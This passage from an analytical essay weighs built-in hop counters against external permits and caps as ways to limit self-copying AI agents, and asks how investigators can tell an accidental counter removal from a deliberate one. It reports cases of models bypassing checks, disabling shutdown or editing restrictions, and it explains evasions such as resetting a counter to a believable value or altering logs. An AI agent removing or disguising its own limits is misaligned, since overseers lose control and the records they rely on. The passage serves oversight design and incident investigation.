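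Another ruling reached a different result for SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping automated programs out of its search results. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), reports that the court compared SearchGuard to a door that recognises residents' faces and stays shut for other visitors. It didn't matter to the court that people could still read the same pages. The court was deciding only whether Reddit's allegations were plausible enough for the case to continue.

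An instruction in a prompt not to make copies is a request, like robots.txt. A hop counter is harder to classify because it blocks copying at zero, like a lock, but the agent controls the program that enforces it. The counter therefore works only while the agent leaves it in place, much as robots.txt works only on a crawler whose maker has chosen to comply. Stripping the counter still leaves more evidence than ignoring an instruction, because it leaves a changed program as well as the extra copies.

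### The odds that a removal is deliberate

How strongly a removal suggests that an agent is deliberately spreading depends on how often harmless agents also remove the limit. Suppose 10,000 unrelated agents carry a limit and 1% of them, or 100, are deliberately spreading, either because an attacker told them to or for some reason of their own. If 90% of those 100 remove the limit, that makes 90 removals. If 0.1% of the other 9,900 also remove it, that adds about ten. An agent that removed the limit would then have about a 90% chance of being one that is deliberately spreading.

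If 5% of the harmless agents remove the limit, they account for 495 removals. Deliberate spreaders then account for only 90 of the 585 removals, or about 15%, so an investigator who treated every removal as proof of intent to spread would be wrong about 85% of the time.

In general, if a share *p* of agents are deliberately spreading, a share *d* of those remove the limit and a share *f* of the others do, the probability is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table keeps *d* at 90% and varies the other two:

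| Agents deliberately spreading | 0.1% of others remove the limit | 1% of others | 5% of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 48% | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 8% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Nobody has measured any of these rates. One in 100 may be far too high for agents that companies use for office work, and far too low for agents that investigators find on hacked machines. The same edit should therefore worry an investigator more on a hacked machine than in an office. It makes little difference whether deliberate spreaders remove the limit 90% or 100% of the time. In the most favourable case in the table, the probability would rise only from 90% to 91%.

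False stops are an important source of harmless removals. In the earlier example of 10,000 jobs, 150 agents removed the limit to finish legitimate work and another 12 removed it during accidents. If 100 deliberate spreaders were also active and 90 of them removed their limits, only 36% of removals would come from deliberate spreaders. With the higher limit in that example, only about six agents would remove it for work, and the share would rise to 83%. A higher limit therefore makes a removal stronger evidence of deliberate spreading, but it stops accidents later.

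These calculations count each line of copies once. Because descendants inherit the edited program, a single edit that removes the counter may result in 4,096 agents without one. Investigators have to find the agent that made the edit before they can ask why it made it.

### Error, misunderstanding, task pursuit and concealment

A person who cuts a padlock usually knows they aren't supposed to. That assumption is weaker for an AI agent that removes a replication limit, because agents routinely edit files as part of their work. An agent can deliberately make the edit without knowing that anyone would object.

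A limit can disappear in at least four ways, and each would leave somewhat different evidence:

| | What happens | What investigators might find |
|---|---|---|
| Copying error | A transfer leaves out the settings file or damages it | No command that edits the counter, and the same loss when they run the transfer again |
| Misunderstanding | The agent mistakes a working limit for a fault | Reasoning about a fault, and no edit when testers explain the limit |
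| Task pursuit | The agent understands the limit but removes it to finish its job | Fewer removals when less work remains |
| Concealment | The agent removes the limit and hides the change | Altered logs, or a false number where the real one should be |

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes a simpler distinction. A bad action is a mistake if the AI system didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and continued anyway. By that definition, copying errors and misunderstandings are mistakes, but task pursuit is misalignment even if the agent has no interest in spreading beyond what its job requires.

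The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The post gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was only confused, perhaps while trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. A model that meant to escape monitoring would find a way around the filter. Similarly, write protection on the settings file might stop an agent that misread its hop counter, but an agent determined to spread could build a new agent without one.

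Alarming behavior often has an innocent explanation. The post lists ten cases in which researchers found one. In one of them, Google's Gemini 3 Pro broke an explicit instruction to use only a certain tool. The tool was corrupted, and the model stopped breaking the instruction once researchers told it what to do if the tool failed. An agent that finds an unexplained counter at zero is in much the same position. Researchers similarly disagree about models that disable a shutdown mechanism. This can look like self-preservation, but Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes it to unclear priorities in the instructions.

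Investigators can look for intent in the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they act. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses that reasoning to separate agents that planned a harmful result from agents that caused it by accident while pursuing a harmless goal. For a hop counter, investigators would need signs that the agent knew what the limit was for. A plan to edit the file wouldn't be enough, since an agent making an honest repair also plans its edit.

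They can also change the situation and see whether the behavior changes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model had to make a small change to some software, but an automatic check blocked the change because the software already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors.

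The researchers asked whether the model was avoiding work or had misread the task. When they reduced the number of errors, it got around the check less often, as they would expect if it was avoiding work. When they described the situation as somebody else's and asked for advice, it never recommended leaving the errors. They then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. It didn't choose the narrower review more often after getting around the check, so they found no sign of a cover-up. They concluded that the model was lazy but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They warned that the model might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

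Investigators could study a removed hop limit in the same way. They could give the same model a job with 12 computers left to do, then three, then none, and see whether removals become rarer. In a separate conversation, they could ask the model whether an agent in that position should raise its own limit. If the model's answer is no but it still raises the limit when given the job, misunderstanding becomes a less likely explanation.

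Signs of concealment would be much stronger evidence of intent than the removal alone. Suppose that, of the 585 agents that removed the limit in the earlier example, 60% of the deliberate spreaders and 1% of the others hid the change. The agents that hid it would then include 54 deliberate spreaders and about five others, so the probability of deliberate spreading rises from 15% to 92%. But concealment mainly shows that an agent expected somebody to object, and an agent might hide an edit just to finish its job without interruption.

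In the Toronto experiment, removing the faulty environment check from a crashed copy was a fairly sensible repair. Removing a planned target from the forbidden list looks more like task pursuit, because the list was working.

Both edits show that the agents put their task above a restriction, but not that they wanted to escape. The researchers had given every agent the task of spreading, so an edit that helped it spread can't show whether it would have spread without being asked. Guan and colleagues' appendix on unexpected behavior also doesn't describe any agent hiding an edit.

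*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported incidents outside laboratories, told its automated classifier to assume an ordinary error when the evidence was unclear. This reduces false accusations but will miss some agents that knew what they were doing. The study expects ordinary error to become a less plausible explanation for some behavior as models get better at understanding instructions. But better understanding wouldn't rule out task pursuit, since an agent can understand a limit and still put its task first.

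### Deleting a counter and resetting it

Johnston distinguishes between defeating a container's seal and just cutting it off. Defeating a seal means opening it and then resealing the container, with the original seal or a counterfeit, so that nobody notices. If the seal is cut off, the inspector will see that it is missing. Deleting a hop counter is like cutting off the seal, while resetting the counter is like putting on a new seal.

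Suppose a line starts with a hop limit of 3 and the agent in generation 3 resets its number from zero to 3:

| Generation | Number the agent should carry | Number an inspector finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | should not exist | 2 |
| 5 | should not exist | 1 |
| 6 | should not exist | 0 |

Every number in the last column is normal. An inspector who looks only at the agent in generation 4 finds a 2 and concludes that the agent is in generation 1. The agent's program still contains a working check. The inspector can discover the reset only by knowing the agent's true generation.

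Counting the whole population can also expose a reset, if the inspector can find all the agents. If a single first agent starts with the number 3 and each agent makes at most two copies, at most two agents can ever carry a 2. Finding eight of them proves that someone or something raised a number, even if nobody can tell which agent did it. This doesn't work if several first agents started at about the same time and nobody recorded how many.

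A counter can be reset for reasons other than disguise. A program that reloads its default settings at every start also resets the counter, but then every new agent starts at 3. The agent in the table lets its counter run down and resets it only at zero. A single reading of 3 fits both patterns, but investigators who know the counter's value in every generation can tell them apart.

Deleting the check openly may be less suspicious than quietly resetting a number. An agent trying to pass inspection has a reason to leave a believable number behind, while an agent that is only repairing a failed copy does not. However, a reset can also be the easiest repair, since it changes only one number.

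An intruder can erase stored evidence of tampering, so Johnston proposed "anti-evidence" seals. These hold information showing that nobody has opened the container, and opening it destroys that information at once. One prototype, the Time Trap, uses parts that cost less than $8. It generates a code that changes over time in a way outsiders can't predict. Opening the container displays the current code and erases all the later ones, so an intruder can't produce the right code at the next inspection.

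This design wouldn't work with an ordinary file, because an agent that controls its machine can save the secret before changing the counter and restore it afterwards. The secret would have to be in a chip that the agent can't read, or on another machine. It would also have to disappear as soon as the counter changed, and a counter in an ordinary settings file can't reliably trigger that.

### What the signal needs

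An observer outside the agent has to monitor copying. This could be a cloud provider, a company's network team or the software that runs the virtual machines. Each time an agent is copied, the observer would record the parent, the copy and the time, and store that record where no agent can change it. Each agent's generation can then be worked out from these records, regardless of the number the agent displays. The records don't cover activity the observer can't see, so a copy that leaves the company's network and later returns might look like a new first agent.

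Outsiders who can see every copy being made may also be able to block copies, in which case they can enforce the limit without the built-in counter. The counter is more useful as evidence when they can see the copies but can't control the machines, or when they don't want to stop legitimate work automatically.

The counter's error message also has to explain the limit, because "Copy failed: value 0" looks like a fault. From a better message, the agent would learn that a person set the limit to prevent unwanted copying, that it must not change the limit, and how to ask for more copies. Suppose this wording cut the removal rate among harmless agents from 5% to 0.5%. If 1% of agents were deliberately spreading, the probability that a removal came from one of them would rise from 15% to about 65%. An agent that edits the counter after reading such a message probably hasn't mistaken the limit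 for a fault, though it may have lost track of the message or doubted that it was genuine.

A reminder at the right moment may help too. In one of the ten cases with innocent explanations, Kimi K2 Thinking often copied test answers into a prompt that was supposed to improve another model's general mathematical ability. It stopped when the harness made it write down after every turn whether it risked doing this. A harness could also ask an agent to state whether it is about to change a limit. An agent that had overlooked the question might then stop, and a false answer would give investigators much better evidence of intent than the edit alone.

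False stops also need to be rare because someone has to investigate the removals. If investigating one removal takes a day, the 585 removals in the earlier example would take one person more than two years of working days, and most would turn out to be harmless. The 100 removals in the more favourable case would take about five months. A team that sees too many harmless cases may stop investigating removals properly.

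An agent's own logs can't establish why it removed a limit. An agent that can edit its counter can often edit its logs, and a missing entry may mean that nothing happened, that the agent deleted the entry, or that the logging program failed. For this reason, Guan and colleagues checked their worm's logs from outside. Even an accurate entry, such as "fixed broken counter", records only what the agent did and the reason it gave, and an agent hiding its purpose could write the same entry as an honest one.

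To test that explanation, investigators need the agent's instructions and messages, along with copies of its files from before and after the edit. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats saved transcripts and file snapshots as the minimum for recreating an incident. Testers can then run the same model from just before the edit, change one thing, such as the wording of the limit, and see whether it makes the same choice. An exact replay may still be impossible if the agent was using live services that have since changed. If the agent spread to other people's machines, the files may be gone before anyone looks for them, unless an outside system saved them while the agent was running.

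## Does a weak limit create false assurance, or add a useful layer?

A limit that takes little effort to add can still do harm if it leads people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. For example, a company that would never let its agents copy themselves freely might allow copying once each agent carries a hop counter. If the counter then fails, the company has more uncontrolled agents than it would have had without one.

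### How a counter can make things worse

In the earlier example of 100 runaway incidents among 10,000 jobs, a removable limit stopped 88 and failed in 12. Suppose this success leads the company to let agents copy themselves in ten times as many jobs. If incidents stay equally common, there will be 1,000 of them and 120 will get past the limit, which is more than the 100 the company would have had with no limit and the original 10,000 jobs.

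In general, if a limit stops a share *s* of incidents and people respond by permitting *k* times as much copying, the number of uncontrolled incidents is multiplied by *k*(1 − *s*). The limit does net harm when *k* exceeds 1/(1 − *s*), which is about 8.3 in this example. Against agents that want to keep copying and can edit the counter, the limit might stop only 5% of incidents, and permitting 6% more copying would outweigh the benefit. Nobody seems to have measured how people respond to such counters, so *k* could be close to one.

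Testers can underestimate how often two layers fail together if they multiply the layers' failure rates. Suppose an external limit fails against one in 100 agents that try to get past it, and a hop counter fails against one in ten agents in routine trials. Multiplying gives a combined failure rate of one in 1,000. But in a real escape, the agents that reach the counter have already beaten a network control or a permit system, so they can almost certainly disable the counter by editing a settings file. If they always do, the two layers together fail once in 100 attempts, as often as the external limit alone. A company that required one in 1,000 and relied on the multiplied figure would approve an arrangement that fails ten times as often as it allows.

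False stops can also weaken better limits. Staff whose jobs keep failing at a badly chosen counter will look for the setting that turns it off, and if that setting also controls an external quota, they will disable the quota too. Agents may do the same, as the Toronto worm's agents did when they removed a faulty check from their copies. If an agent leaves a note that the counter is broken, later agents may delete counters that work.

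### The dispute over beneficial viruses

Security researchers had a similar argument in the 1990s about whether self-copying programs could ever be safe enough to be useful. Fred Cohen, an American computer scientist, had been experimenting with computer viruses since 1983. He ran his tests with the knowledge and consent of the people who managed the computers, according to his *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (1984). He came to believe that some viruses could do good. In *Interview with Fred Cohen*, he defines a benevolent virus as one "used for good purposes". According to a profile by USC Viterbi, the University of Southern California's engineering school, his standard example was the maintenance virus, which would delete old files, clear disk space and check for errors, tasks administrators otherwise did by hand.

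The fullest criticism came from Vesselin Bontchev, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's Virus Test Center. His paper *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* describes two limits in Cohen's design. A maintenance virus copied itself to a machine only if the user had created a special file there to invite it. Each virus also recorded how much work it had done, and a built-in mechanism killed any offspring that did too little, which should have kept the population to a useful size.

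Bontchev acknowledged that this design let administrators shut down every copy by deleting the invitation files, and that nobody would get the virus without asking for it. But the virus checked only the invitation file's name, which didn't prove that the invitation was genuine. The viruses were also shell scripts, short programs in readable text, so an attacker could easily remove the safety check. The copying was also pointless, because each machine could run its own scheduled cleaning program.

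Bontchev also worried more generally that whoever releases a virus can't control or predict where it will go. It may even reach a kind of computer that didn't exist when its author tested it, and if the author finds a bug, recalling all the copies is almost impossible. A faulty hop counter would be just as hard to correct once the copies had spread.

Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center had already run into a similar problem. In 1982 they described a worm, a program that spread to idle workstations on their network and used them for shared calculations. The worm couldn't check whether its copies were intact. Bontchev writes that worms left running overnight often got out of control, and that damaged copies crashed machines across the network until the researchers gave up the experiments.

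The dispute also produced some evidence of false assurance. Virus writers quoted Cohen's ideas to excuse their own releases, often without understanding them. Cruncher, one of the viruses Bontchev examined, compressed files to save disk space and asked permission before installing itself. A user could tell it to install without asking but could not permanently refuse it. Another virus encrypted disks and reportedly sometimes installed itself after the user had said no. The virus writers had added a permission prompt to an ordinary virus and presented it as a controlled tool.

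Bontchev didn't reject all self-copying software. He attributed much of the dispute to definitions, because Cohen's definition of a virus was broad enough to include an ordinary disk-copying program. He also proposed a safer design that doesn't copy itself by default. An administrator who wants the program publishes an invitation with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The program has to prove its identity with a signature before the machine accepts it. Administrators can also send signed orders to update or terminate it.

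Bontchev's design keeps the virus's check of the machine from Cohen's design and adds a check of the virus by the machine. A copy that has lost its built-in check therefore still can't enter the machine unless it finds another way in. Replacing a built-in hop limit with an external one makes the same change.

The security writer Schneier (2008) objects in *Benevolent Worms* that repairing other people's computers without their consent is wrong, even if the repair is a good one. No limit on copying answers this objection, because a worm that stops after 15 machines has still entered 15 machines uninvited. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their AI worm to find and patch weaknesses. Doing this on a company's own network raises no problem of consent, but someone who trusted a hop counter to keep the worm there might let it copy itself with no other barrier.

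### Adding a weak limit without relying on it

Defenders of weak limits can reply that the harm comes from using a weak limit in place of a stronger one. The company that allowed ten times as much copying treated its counter as a reason to be less careful elsewhere. If it had kept its old rules and added the counter, uncontrolled incidents would have fallen from 100 to 12.

The Toronto experiment shows how to use a weak limit without depending on it for containment. Guan and colleagues relied on the hypervisor's network controls to contain the worm. The worm also checked at startup whether it was running in a virtual machine, but they kept that check only to prevent accidents.

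The startup check was still useful because it covered a mistake that the outer controls couldn't. If a researcher had launched the worm on an ordinary laptop, where there would have been no hypervisor around it, the check would have stopped the program before an agent could edit it. The list of forbidden targets added less protection, since the outer layer already blocked traffic to those machines.

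The team also restricted access to the source code and left out features that would help the worm hide. These precautions make it less likely that somebody else will start a copy, though they don't stop one that is already running.

Readers can still confuse the layers. The preprint's opening ethics statement lists network controls, isolation and "launch attestation" in a single sentence. If "launch attestation" means the worm's own startup check, someone who reads only this statement could easily give that check the same weight as the network controls.

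The reply is sound, but it depends on people behaving as the Toronto team did, and the virus writers who quoted Cohen did not. A team short of time may also add a counter in an afternoon and never build the external limit, even if everyone on the team knows the external limit is stronger. One way to find out whether a company relies on its counter is to ask whether it would run the same agents without the counter.

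### Limits enforced from outside

A company that wants an external limit can require an agent to get a permit from a separate service each time it starts a copy. The service uses its own records to work out the agent's generation and decide whether to allow the copy. If it approves, it issues a single-use permit, and the host machine won't start a copy without one. The service doesn't use the generation number in the agent's own files, so changing that number doesn't bypass the limit.

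Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, considered a related external limit, on how many times information could pass from one user to the next. With a limit of one step, a user could accept a colleague's program without worrying about whom the colleague had trusted. Cohen found the idea promising but impractical to apply precisely, and thought that only isolation was certain to work. A permit service's task is easier because it has to track only launches, not every transfer of information.

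The service can impose a hop limit of 3 by refusing every request from generation 3. If it judges each request separately instead, it may give less protection than its refusals suggest. In the simulation by Takashita described earlier, a population can escape, which means reaching 100,000 agents, only if the chance of approval is above 1/*b*, where *b* is the number of requests each agent makes:

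| Requests per agent | Share refused | Copies per agent, on average | Populations that escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0.9 | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 1.5 | 89% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 1.5 | 72% |
| 8 | 81% | 1.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 89% | 0.9 | 0% |

A service that refuses 81% of requests still fails about two times in three if each agent makes eight requests. Agents can also ask again. At an approval rate of 10%, going from eight requests to 20 raises the average number of copies from 0.8 to two. Takashita points out that this calculation wouldn't hold for software that remembers its refusals. Remembering them would make the limit better, because an agent would gain nothing by repeating a request.

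A permit system also has to be able to withhold something the agent needs. Takashita asked a commercial coding agent to list its 143 tools and sort them by what they could do. For five of the ten kinds of effect, removing the named tools made no difference because the agent could get the same result through a shell, a tool that runs any command. Starting another agent was an exception, because the shell lacked the necessary credential. The inventory covers one session and relies on the agent's own reading of its tool descriptions. The agents in Palisade Research's tests installed downloadable models on other machines, which requires no credential from an AI company. A permit service therefore has to control the machines as well as the accounts.

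Another option is to let the surrounding software count. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that repairs faulty programs for AI chips. It doesn't copy itself, but it could easily go on repairing forever. The surrounding software enforces four limits, whatever the agent reports: 240 turns per session, 600 turns per task, five rounds of repair, and a maximum running time. Starting a new session doesn't reset the task's count, so an agent can use at most two and a half sessions' worth of turns on each task. The software keeps the counts in a permanent log, so they survive a crash.

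The researchers worried that an agent might stop too early as well as run too long. If it could negotiate its own stopping point, it might give up on difficult cases to improve its average results. To reduce false stops, the software starts each task with 480 turns and grants the remaining 120 only if it finds objective evidence of progress. A copy budget could work the same way. In the earlier example of an agent that kept adding copies because its load figures were stuck, the software would find no improvement after two copies and block the third.

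Sun and colleagues kept these limits on in every experiment, so their results don't show what the agent would have done if it could edit the counter. For a self-copying agent, the counting software would also have to stay on a machine the agent can't change.

The simplest external limit is a cap on total activations. One shared counter rises whenever any agent starts, and once it reaches the cap, no more agents can start. Takashita tried this with a branching number of 2. Without a cap, 90% of populations escaped, but none escaped with a cap of 4,096 activations.

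That result follows by definition, because escape meant reaching 100,000 agents and the population could start only 4,096. A cap of 50,000 would have worked just as well. The simulation also had no agents trying to get past the cap, so it can't show how well a real one would hold. It does show why a cap is more dependable than case-by-case approval, which fails if agents make more requests than expected. A cap holds the total to the same number however many they make.

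The size of the cap still matters. If every agent makes two copies, the population reaches 4,095 by generation 11, so at one generation an hour the cap allows about 11 hours of unchecked growth. A company that can tolerate only 15 agents needs a cap of 15. Counting every start also catches an agent that keeps restarting itself or schedules its own return, which a hop limit would miss. But one runaway line of copies can use up the allowance and leave nothing for useful agents. If ten data centres each keep their own count, the real cap is ten times higher.

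### Machines that nobody supervises

All these external limits need someone to run the permit service or the counter and to control the machines where copies start. Nobody does this on a hacked television box or a forgotten server. Guan and colleagues built their worm for this situation. It used a downloadable model on captured GPUs, so no AI company could refuse or slow its requests. Once several captured machines could run the model, shutting down one wouldn't stop the rest.

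Some agents remain under external control even there. An agent that copies only its harness and calls a company's model depends on that company wherever it runs, and the company can count its requests or close its account. An agent that carries its own model or can install one is harder to control. A built-in limit is the only replication limit available for it, and is easiest to remove in this setting because the agent controls the whole machine and can try repeatedly. Nobody outside records the edit, so the removal probably won't serve as evidence either. Anyone who launches such an agent to spread it has little reason to include a limit, unless the limit serves their own plans.

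A hop counter might still help with agents that end up on unsupervised machines by mistake. Suppose an error in an address list makes a company's agents install copies on servers outside its network, where its permit service has no effect. The agents have no reason to keep spreading, so the counter would probably stop them after a few generations. It probably wouldn't stop an agent that had broken through the company's external limits, since doing that is harder than editing a counter.

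Suppose 50 lines of agents reach outside machines, 45 by mistake and five by breaking out. If the counter stops 90% of the accidental lines and none of the breakouts, it ends about 40 of the 50, but all five of the most dangerous lines continue.

A renewable permission would suit stray agents better than a hop counter, because a counter still lets the last copies run indefinitely. An agent could stop unless it received a newly signed permission each day, following Bontchev's rule that the default should be not to copy. A lost copy would then shut down without anyone finding it. However, the agent could still delete the check, and a broken connection would also stop useful agents.

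### When a built-in limit is worth adding

On a supervised network, a built-in limit is worth considering if the company already has an external cap that it would accept on its own. The built-in limit should normally take effect first. For example, if each agent accidentally started two copies, a hop limit of 3 would stop the spread from one agent at 15 agents, leaving most of an external cap of 100 for other work. Staff should be able to turn off the built-in limit without weakening the cap, and testers should not count it as protection against agents that can edit their own files.

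The main drawback is then false stops. In the earlier example, the counter ended 88 accidents but also blocked 350 useful jobs, because 70% of the 500 agents with a legitimate need for more copies did not remove it. On those figures, the counter is worthwhile only if the average accident does at least four times as much harm as a blocked job. An accident that adds a few dollars to a cloud bill may not do that much harm, while one that crashes a hospital's network easily would. A higher limit or a quick way to ask for more copies would reduce the harm from false stops.

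If an agent could get its own model onto unsupervised machines, the company should assume it has no replication limit when deciding whether to release it. If the company would still release the agent, a counter or a renewable permission is a low-effort precaution against stray copies, but the counter shouldn't be what makes release acceptable.
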